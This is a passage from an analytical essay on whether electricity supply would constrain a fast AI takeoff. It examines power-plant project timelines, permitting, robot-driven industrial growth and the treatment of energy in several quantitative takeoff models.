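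Bitcoin's record is not an upper limit on growth, however, because a richer industry might have found much more electricity. In most years the price of the coin determined how much power miners wanted, and they could rarely afford to build new power plants. Supply was sometimes the limit, and the clearest sign is the warehouses full of machines in 2021. In Cambridge's 2024 survey, 47% of companies still named a lack of places to install machines as a serious constraint, more than named a shortage of loans or investors.

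## Whether AI could speed up the building of power supply

In 2021, Bitcoin miners with unused machines in warehouses could only wait for someone to build them a site. An AI developer in the same position could put its AI systems to work on the shortage. Premise 5 is that automated research cannot remove the delay soon. Testing this premise requires separating the time spent on thinking from the time spent on waiting, manufacturing and building.

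### A five-year project in parts

The table splits a typical five-year American power plant project into stages. The durations are illustrative, since real projects vary a lot.

| Stage | Years | What AI research could shorten | What needs robots, factories or new laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and grid study | 1 | Preparing data, running simulations | Fixed application windows |
| Permits and hearings | 1.5 | Drafting applications, modelling pollution | Notice periods, hearings, lawsuits |
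| Manufacture | 1.5 | Scheduling, designs that avoid scarce parts | Casting, machining, factory space |
| Site work | 0.75 | Planning and logistics | Digging, lifting, wiring |
| Testing | 0.25 | Diagnosing faults | Trial runs at full power |

AI that works only on computers would mostly affect the first stage. If it halved the study and changed nothing else, the project would still take 4.5 years. Suppose instead that AI and robots halve every stage except permits. The project then takes

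1.5 + (5 − 1.5)/2 = 3.25 years

which is 1.75 years less. If permits took three of the five years, the saving would be only one year. Even if every other stage became instantaneous, the project in the table would take 1.5 years. Jones and Tonetti, who model automation across the whole economy, call such tasks "weak links". When every task is essential, even infinite output of some of them leaves total production finite.

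The saving also shrinks if stages overlap. A developer that orders its equipment while it waits for permits needs 3.5 years before any speed-up. Halving everything except permits then saves one year. Faster manufacture contributes nothing to that saving, because the equipment would only arrive earlier and sit unused.

### AI in grid studies

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers utilities AI agents that prepare data and run the simulation software their engineers already use. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports AWS's claim that the utility Duke Energy cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. That is a vendor's figure, and two weeks is a small part of a process that often takes a year or more.

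Brookhaven National Laboratory's GridSearch system learns to predict the results of slow physics calculations. Hendrik Hamann, the laboratory's chief AI scientist for science and security, says in R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* that data centre studies that took months, sometimes years, now take minutes. But GridSearch is a screening tool, so engineers would presumably still do a full study of the site it picked. It may be most useful for finding places where the grid already has room, since a developer that connects there avoids much of the construction.

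Faster simulation doesn't necessarily need AI. The software company envelio says its physics solver simulates a year on the grid in under 30 seconds instead of days or weeks (T&D World, *envelio Aims to Accelerate Simulation, Reduce Grid Interconnection Backlog through 'Physics-First' Software*).

Nobody has yet shown that these tools shorten the whole wait for a grid connection. PJM uses HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, to review applications. When the project launched in 2025, Utility Dive reported that PJM could not say how much time it would save, though Tapestry had helped Chile's grid operator cut some planning tasks from days to hours. In August 2026, PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) said the tool's impact still had to be evaluated. Hitachi (2025) announced a goal of cutting analysis time at the Southwest Power Pool by 80%. Howland's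 *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform* (2026) reported that Advanced Energy United, an industry group, had no evidence by June 2026 that American grid operators were processing requests faster.

PJM's plan to halve its study time relies mainly on new rules. The Vanguard USA reports that one full system impact study would replace three. Even very fast studies would leave many projects stalled. POWER Magazine's *PJM’s First Reformed Queue Cycle Draws 811 Projects, 220 GW* reports that developers have signed agreements to connect 103 GW of generation in PJM's region since 2020, but only 23 GW has started operating. Another 54 GW needs nothing more from PJM, and developers name permits as their greatest obstacle. PJM has an interest in blaming others, but these projects have already finished their studies, so slow studies cannot explain why they are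 stalled now.

### Permits and hearings

AI could improve permit applications. At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, the state ruled the first air permit applications incomplete, and new modelling later doubled the estimated pollution from the replacement plan. Good software might have caught both problems before the developers applied, but it would not have brought about an earlier public hearing or settled the dispute in the state Supreme Court.

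Opponents of new power projects can use the same AI tools. If a residents' group can produce a detailed technical objection in an afternoon, agencies will have more to answer. Making applications easier to prepare could also encourage even more speculative requests, which would lengthen the queues the tools are meant to shorten.

### Factories that build factories

Robots would affect the stages of building power supply that computers cannot. Forethought estimates about an 80% chance that the chip production loop, which depends on robots, could sustain accelerating progress by itself, because doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build. The estimate excludes regulation and other human obstacles.

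Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, extends the idea to all of industry. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, starts from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then replaces the workers with chips and robots that cost about $30,000 each. This gives the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from the technical series behind the essay, estimates that rate at about 0.79 a year with factories running on emergency schedules, or a doubling every ten or eleven months. With today's schedules and ten times the cost of automation, doubling takes just over two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows production methods to adapt and estimates a doubling time of four to eight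 months.

The present economy could not start at that pace, because it makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods. A simple model shows how long the changeover might take. Investors put a share s of current output Y into an automated sector each year, and the sector's capital K also grows by itself at the rate g:

dK/dt = gK + sY

If producing one unit of yearly output takes v units of capital, total output has doubled after

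t = ln(1 + gv/s)/g years

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* gets about five years when s is 13% and about twelve when it is 0.1%. The result depends much less on s than on g because s is inside the logarithm.

Electricity grows more slowly than any other important sector in Binder's detailed model, because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. With realistic construction lags and savings, electricity output doubles in four to five years, then doubles again in roughly half that time.

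These estimates start from the point when machines can do all physical work, which Forethought expects to come after AI research is automated. An intelligence explosion that took a year or two might be over before the first robot-built power plant opened. But AI developers would not need to wait for the power supply to double. If efficiency stayed constant, a developer with 2 GW would need about 15% of American capacity to increase its compute a hundredfold. Steady growth that doubled supply in four years would add 15% in about ten months. Construction lags would slow the start, and the new factories would use much of the added power.

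*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to very fast growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted. The questions it leaves open include regulation and physical bottlenecks.

### Energy payback

A power system that grows on its own energy has another speed limit. Its energy payback time is how long it must run to produce the energy that went into building it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day pays back in ten days. If the owner uses all its output to make more panels, the fleet grows by at most a tenth each day. In general,

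maximum growth rate = 1/payback time

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that, in an economy that runs on electricity, solar power would take about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it. This limits its growth rate to 0.64 a year, so solar power would need at least 13 months or so to double using only its own energy. If only a tenth of the output went into new panels, doubling would take 11 years.

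The energy needed to make solar panels hardly limits AI's first few hundred gigawatts, because today's power plants can supply it. Building enough solar to deliver an average of 100 GW would take about 1,400 TWh, or 5% of the electricity the world used in 2025. The limit would matter later, once the new supply was large compared with the old one.

Binder thinks it is physically possible for solar power to recover the energy used to build it much faster. Most of a panel's mass helps it survive outdoors for decades, so he designs a system that lasts one year. Even with storage and 1,000 km of power lines, the system would recover the energy used to build it in about ten days. With factories and supply-chain delays included, it could double about every 16 days. But the design assumes decades of engineering progress and depends on perovskite cells that nobody yet produces on a large scale, so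 it is better evidence of what physics allows than of what AI could build within a few years.

### Ores, chips and building time

A shortage of ore seems unlikely to be the first obstacle. Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc from poorer deposits would take two to three times as much capital, but would lower the economy's growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77. His fast solar design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, more than 3,000 times the capacity of all AI data centres at the end of 2025. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times larger.

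The total supply of energy is an even more distant limit. Figures in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) imply that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 8,600 times the energy people use now. Consumption that doubled every year would take about 13 years to reach that level.

Chip factories are a more serious worry. One reader of Binder's first post argued that advanced semiconductor production could easily be the bottleneck, because it is very complex and has long lead times. Binder doubts this, since chips are a small part of the capital his model needs, but he concedes he hasn't investigated in detail and that broad industry categories may hide such a bottleneck.

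Even without robots, construction can be much faster than usual. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could plausibly finish factories in three to six months.

### The fastest expansions so far

| Expansion | Approximate growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft output, 1940–1944 | 6,000 to 96,000 a year | 1 year |
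| US utilities' generating capacity, 1940–1945 | 40 to 50 GW | 15 years |
| French nuclear capacity, 1980–1990 | 14 to 56 GW | 5 years |
| China's generating capacity, 2025 | 16% in one year | 4.5 years |

America's generating capacity grew slowly during the Second World War, even though its wartime industry is the usual example of what a determined country can do. Utilities generated over 50% more electricity in 1945 than in 1940 with only a quarter more capacity, mostly by running their plants harder. Car companies could convert existing factories to make aircraft, but no similar conversion produced power plants.

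France's reactors came online quickly in the 1980s because the government had committed to a mass programme in 1974. It ordered many copies of a few designs, which let factories and building crews repeat their work. The first large gains still took several years.

China is the most relevant example of a fast build-out today. Measured by average output, its additions in 2025 were only about 10% of existing supply, a pace that doubles supply in seven years. In Binder's model, where machines that work nonstop replace China's human workers, electricity supply doubles in four to five years, which is faster but not wildly so.

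### Emergency powers and refusals

Permitting is the stage that AI affects least, and governments control it. In April 2025 the US Interior Department announced emergency procedures to finish environmental reviews of many energy projects on federal land in 14 or 28 days, instead of up to a year or two. If a 28-day process replaced the 1.5 years of permits in the worked example, the project would take about 3.6 years. If AI and robots also halved the time for all the other stages, it would take a little over 1.8 years.

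The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president move chosen orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue. That could get one developer its turbines or transformers sooner while delaying other customers' orders.

Fast tracks with less drastic powers save less time. Howland (2026), in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*, reports that in June 2026 federal regulators let PJM fast-track up to ten large projects a year, provided they can start operating within three years. In October, PJM accepted the first three, which have a combined capacity of more than 2,100 MW and should come online in mid-2029 (PJM, 2026).

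Governments can also stop construction, as Texas did with a single order in August 2026. Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but thinks it could not prevent one, because the work would move to whichever state or country allowed it. That argument is weaker over months than over decades, because a developer that had to start again in another state could miss most of a two-year explosion. Public opposition would probably also grow if robots were replacing workers.

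Premise 5 therefore holds fairly well for an explosion that lasts a year or two. To finish a new project that normally takes five years within that time, a developer would need capable robots and emergency permits from the start, and would have to apply on the first day. The premise is much weaker for an explosion that takes five years or more, because by then automated industry could be adding power faster than any country has so far.

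## How quantitative takeoff models treat energy

The strength of each premise depends on how fast the explosion would otherwise go. Takeoff models are meant to estimate that speed by describing mathematically how AI capability grows once AI contributes to its own development. But most of them have no variable for electricity, so a fast takeoff in such a model is not evidence that there would be enough power for it.

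Five recent works show the range of approaches. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy as AI automates it. Cunningham and colleagues study when AI research can accelerate itself, as does Ord. Burtsev adds a physical limit to such a model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI would reach certain milestones if compute grew more slowly.

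| Model | Role of energy | Main equation or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | A remote cap on compute, otherwise part of its price | Usable compute = Q/(1 + Q/C_L) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | None | Compute is fixed, or output buys it without delay |
| Ord | None | dA/dt = f(A), with possible limits on A or on its growth |
| Burtsev | One part of a limit on deployment | C_req ≤ C_phys |
| Whitfill and colleagues | None, but users can enter slower compute growth | Growth in capability is proportional to growth in compute |

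### A distant cap and a rising price

In *GATE*, a planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research. Chips and research add to effective compute, which automates more tasks. Automation raises output, and the planner can spend part of the increase on more chips.

*GATE* bases its link between compute and automation on Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model. Davidson's "FLOP gap" is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute between AI that begins to affect the economy significantly and AI that can do every task. In *GATE*, each tenfold increase in effective compute within this gap automates an equal share of tasks.

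Suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude. If software efficiency triples each year and compute keeps doubling every seven months, effective compute grows about tenfold a year and crosses the gap in four years. If power stops growing and only chip efficiency improves, by 40% a year, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year and crosses the gap in about 6.4 years. Crossing would take longer if software progress slowed for lack of experiments.

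Energy enters *GATE* directly through a cap on usable compute:

usable compute = Q/(1 + Q/C_L)

Q is the stock of compute, and C_L is a limit of 2 × 10^38 operations a year. Epoch AI derives this limit by assuming that chips reach the theoretical maximum efficiency of present technology, 4 × 10^15 operations per joule, and use 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth. The limit on energy use reflects the concern that waste heat would eventually warm the planet.

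Dividing the limit by the efficiency gives about 1.6 million GW, more than 50,000 times the capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. The cap would reduce the compute of 3,000 GW of chips at maximum efficiency by only about 0.2%, so it has no practical effect on the growth that the electricity argument is about.

Shortages that matter sooner appear only as higher prices. Let x be the compute added each year as a multiple of the existing stock. The formula in *GATE* then multiplies the normal cost of compute by

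((1 + ax)^χ − 1)/(χax)

where a and χ determine how steeply the cost rises. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. One reason is that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, so the model converts a lead time into a price.

For example, with a = 1, χ = 3 and 30% of existing compute lost each year to wear and obsolescence, compute costs about 2.3 times the normal price if the stock doubles in a year, 6 times if it grows tenfold and 14 times if it grows a hundredfold, but a planner with enough money can always buy it.

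This may be a reasonable approximation over a decade, when high prices can pay for new power plants, but it is a poor one over a single year. A user can make compute more expensive by raising a or χ, but no finite price in the formula can represent a hard limit, such as a substation that nobody can finish in time.

Epoch AI's *GATE* leaves out part of the feedback, AI's effect on technology outside computing, partly because including it could make growth explosive. Epoch AI notes that such scenarios would probably need further limits, such as the availability of energy.

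### When revenue buys compute

The basic model in Cunningham and colleagues holds compute fixed. AI capabilities improve algorithms, and better algorithms raise capabilities. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate the first factor at 1 and the third at 6.5, so the condition requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reported gains since early 2025 imply about 9%, which they think is probably too high. At 9%, the strength of the loop is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

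An extended version of the model adds economic feedback. Better AI raises output, which funds more compute and data, which improve AI further. The same equations can describe a single company if output stands for its revenue. In this version, progress accelerates if the original loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1, so the economic loops would have to contribute at least 0.4.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in output raises the compute added each year by 1%, with no delay. During a power shortage, however, extra revenue might add almost no compute for several years, which could prevent acceleration. Suppose all the feedback loops have a combined strength of 1.1, which is enough for acceleration, and the economic loops contribute 0.3 of that through compute and 0.2 through data. Without the compute part, the total falls to 0.8, which is too low.

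Nobody has measured these contributions, so the values here are invented. But they show how a power shortage could stop an acceleration that depends on reinvested revenue but not a purely algorithmic one. Cunningham and colleagues mention power as a possible constraint on future compute but leave it out of their equations. They also expect the economic loops to be slower than the algorithmic one.

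### Ceilings and slower growth

A limit on total power has a different effect from a limit on how quickly people can add it. Ord makes the corresponding distinction for AI capability. A ceiling makes capability level off, a limit on the amount gained per year leads to linear growth, and a limit on the percentage gained per year leads to ordinary exponential growth.

The main variable in this part of Ord's analysis is the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. For AI to reach infinite capability in finite time, generation times must shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Any fixed minimum generation time rules that out, however much each generation improves on the last.

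Capability can accelerate even if each generation takes some minimum time. Suppose a generation with capability A builds a successor with capability A + A². Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. Those four steps take two years if each generation takes six months, but 20 years if each has to wait five years for a new power plant.

Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best intelligence that current hardware, algorithms or training data allow. A grid connection fits better under generation times, because it delays the next step without setting a final level. It would also delay only some steps. Ord's generation times range from seconds for redesigning the software tools around a model, to months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology.

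The fast loops could continue during a power shortage. But Ord thinks the fastest ones would soon run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same, because they cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. If that is right, progress would increasingly depend on the slower loops, and those that needed more power would be limited by the pace of construction.

### Burtsev's physical limit

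Burtsev comes closest to modelling the electricity argument directly. His basic model measures the strength of the research feedback by a reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much improvements in AI raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. These symbols have different meanings in the earlier models. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

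Capability x runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current research approaches. Burtsev places human-level general AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He then requires that

C_req(x) ≤ C_phys(t)

C_req is the compute needed to run a system of capability x, and C_phys is the compute that available infrastructure can support. C_phys depends on power, cooling, networks and buildings together, so electricity has no separate variable. C_req rises exponentially with x, by a factor of 100 between the two thresholds. Headroom, F, is C_phys/C_req when the software reaches human level.

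Burtsev's three cases, with headrooms of 8, 2 and 0.75, all use a software path that takes almost 12 years to get from human level to superintelligence. He does not test the limit against his fastest path, which takes 0.45 years.

The comparison is easy to make from his formulas. If superintelligence needs Q times the compute of human-level AI, infrastructure can support it

ln(Q/F)/g years

after the software reaches human level, where g is the growth rate of C_phys. With his values of Q = 100 and g = 0.25, a headroom of 2 gives a wait of ln(50)/0.25, or about 15.6 years. The software is ready after less than half a year, so infrastructure accounts for nearly all the time.

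Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Compute needed | Headroom | Wait at g = 0.25 | Wait at g = 0.7 | Wait at g = 1.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 8 | 10.1 years | 3.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 times | 2 | 15.6 years | 5.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 times | 0.75 | 19.6 years | 7.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 10 times | 8 | 0.9 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| 10 times | 2 | 6.4 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
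| 10 times | 0.75 | 10.4 years | 3.7 years | 2.2 years |

A growth rate of 0.25 means compute grows 28% a year, which matches the recent improvement in 8-bit computation per watt between Nvidia's chip generations. The first column of waits therefore resembles a world in which power stops growing and companies only replace their chips. At 0.7, compute doubles every year, and at 1.19 it doubles every seven months, as the world's AI capacity has been doing.

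If superintelligence needs a tenfold increase in compute and the headroom is 8, infrastructure would not delay even the fastest path at either of the two higher growth rates. If it needs a hundredfold increase, infrastructure would delay that path by more than a year and a half in every case. The amount of compute required, which nobody knows, therefore matters as much as the speed of construction.

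### Why a faster path has less headroom

Holding headroom constant makes the fast paths look easier to supply than they would be. Software reaches human level after 4.5 years on Burtsev's fastest path, compared with 12.9 years on the path he uses for the three cases, so infrastructure has 8.4 fewer years to grow. At a growth rate of 0.25 a year, infrastructure is about 8.2 times smaller when software reaches human level on the fastest path than on the slower one, so a headroom of 8 on the slower path becomes slightly less than 1 on the fastest.

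The next table uses the same infrastructure for all his software paths. The last two columns give the year, counted from 2026, when both software and infrastructure are ready for superintelligence. Their headroom values refer to the path with a = 3.

| Software path | Human-level software | Superintelligent software | Ready to run, F = 8 | Ready to run, F = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback (a = 0) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
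| a = 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| a = 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 28.5 |
| a = 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 23.0 | 28.5 |
| a = 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 23.0 | 28.5 |

Raising a from 3 to 15 brings superintelligent software forward by almost 20 years. With the better infrastructure, it brings a running system forward by less than two years, because the same buildings and power have to be in place first. With the worse infrastructure, it doesn't change the date of a running system.

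These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the basic timescale to match expert surveys that put human-level AI around 2050, and he has no direct measurements of the parameter *a* or of how quickly research gets harder.

The treatment of software may exaggerate the delay. Burtsev notes that better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so the factor of 100 must be what remains after those savings. Keeping that factor the same is odd on a path where research advances 20 years faster. If the extra research cut the compute needed for superintelligence another 50-fold, there would be no wait at a headroom of 2.

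The model may also understate the delay, because it limits the deployment of AI but not AI's contribution to developing better AI. An AI that needs more compute than exists cannot help design its successor, so the software could arrive later than assumed in the table.

### A forecast with slower compute

Whitfill and colleagues build premise 1 into their model by assuming that experiments are the bottleneck in AI research. They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric from the AI testing organisation METR. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months.

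In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and software efficiency improves only through experiments. Over time, efficiency grows in proportion to the compute used for those experiments. If laboratories divide compute between experiments and training in a constant ratio, both components of effective compute slow down together. The result is

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth/past compute growth)

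If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. This holds only if a given percentage increase in training compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. Whitfill and colleagues check this by comparing different sizes of the open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, since models within each family use nearly the same methods. They find that the relationship is roughly constant over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some sign of diminishing returns at the top of that range, but they do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

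One projection of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028 because of money, not power. Under this projection, AI can do one-week tasks at 50% reliability two years later than on the old trend. It can do one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend. If returns to compute diminish, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

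Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they require happens after the slowdown. If the growth rate halves, a milestone that was two years away arrives two years late, and one that was four years away arrives four years late.

The same formula can show the effect of a frozen power supply. Whitfill and colleagues find that OpenAI's compute and time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. If compute grew only through chip efficiency, at 40% a year, the time horizon would double about every two years instead of every seven months. A tenfold increase would take almost seven years instead of just under two.

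Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. Halving compute growth would then slow the growth of the time horizon by an estimated 45% or so, instead of 50%. But that estimate uses past growth in OpenAI's staff, not the addition of millions of AI researchers. The formula no longer applies if research labour can replace experiments well enough for software progress to accelerate by itself.

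Recent progress has also been faster than the baseline. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time for time horizons at roughly four months. The specific dates are therefore probably too late, though slower compute growth could still delay progress relative to a faster trend. The faster doubling also gives reason to doubt the formula, because unless growth in research compute sped up by a similar proportion, something else is lengthening time horizons.

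### What lead times would change

None of these models tracks an order for power from the day a company places it to the day the electricity arrives. A simple equation shows how much that could matter. Suppose AI companies reinvest their revenue, so that compute grows in proportion to how much they already have. Without delays, dC/dt = gC. If new compute arrives L years after the company pays for it, the equation becomes

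dC/dt = g · C(t − L)

and compute eventually grows at a steady rate s that satisfies s = g · e^(−sL).

If compute would grow tenfold a year without delays, a six-month lead time reduces growth to about 3.5-fold a year, a two-year lead time to 1.9-fold, and a five-year lead time to 1.4-fold. The companies reinvest the same share of revenue in each case, but they grow more slowly with longer lead times because today's deliveries depend on what they could afford when they were smaller.

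A more realistic model would have separate lead times for chips and power. Running compute would be the smaller of what the installed chips can do and what the power supply can support:

running compute = min(chip capacity, power × computation per watt ÷ overhead)

The figures for chip capacity and computation per watt here already account for utilisation. Once power is the smaller term, extra chips add no compute unless they are more efficient than the chips they replace. During the first few years, spending would shift toward more efficient chips, on-site generation and grid connections that other companies already have. A model with a single price for compute cannot show this shift.

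In Burtsev's equations, the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research limits how quickly amplification can proceed but does not change the threshold at R = 1, so adding delays would not necessarily make an accelerating model fizzle out. However much research takes place, a small improvement can grow by a factor of at most about R in each delay period. With R = 2, the fastest it can double is about every six months if the delay is six months, or about every five years if each cycle has to wait five years for a new power plant.

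The size of the delay would also depend on foresight. The planner in the basic version of *GATE* knows the future, so it could order power plants years before it needed them and avoid much of the wait. Real companies have to guess when they will need power. If power took three years to deliver, a company that ordered it one year before the explosion would receive it two years in, while one that waited until the explosion began would receive it three years in. *GATE* has an optional setting in which the planner is uncertain and learns as AI improves. Adding lead times to that setting would show how much an early order is worth if the explosion might never come.
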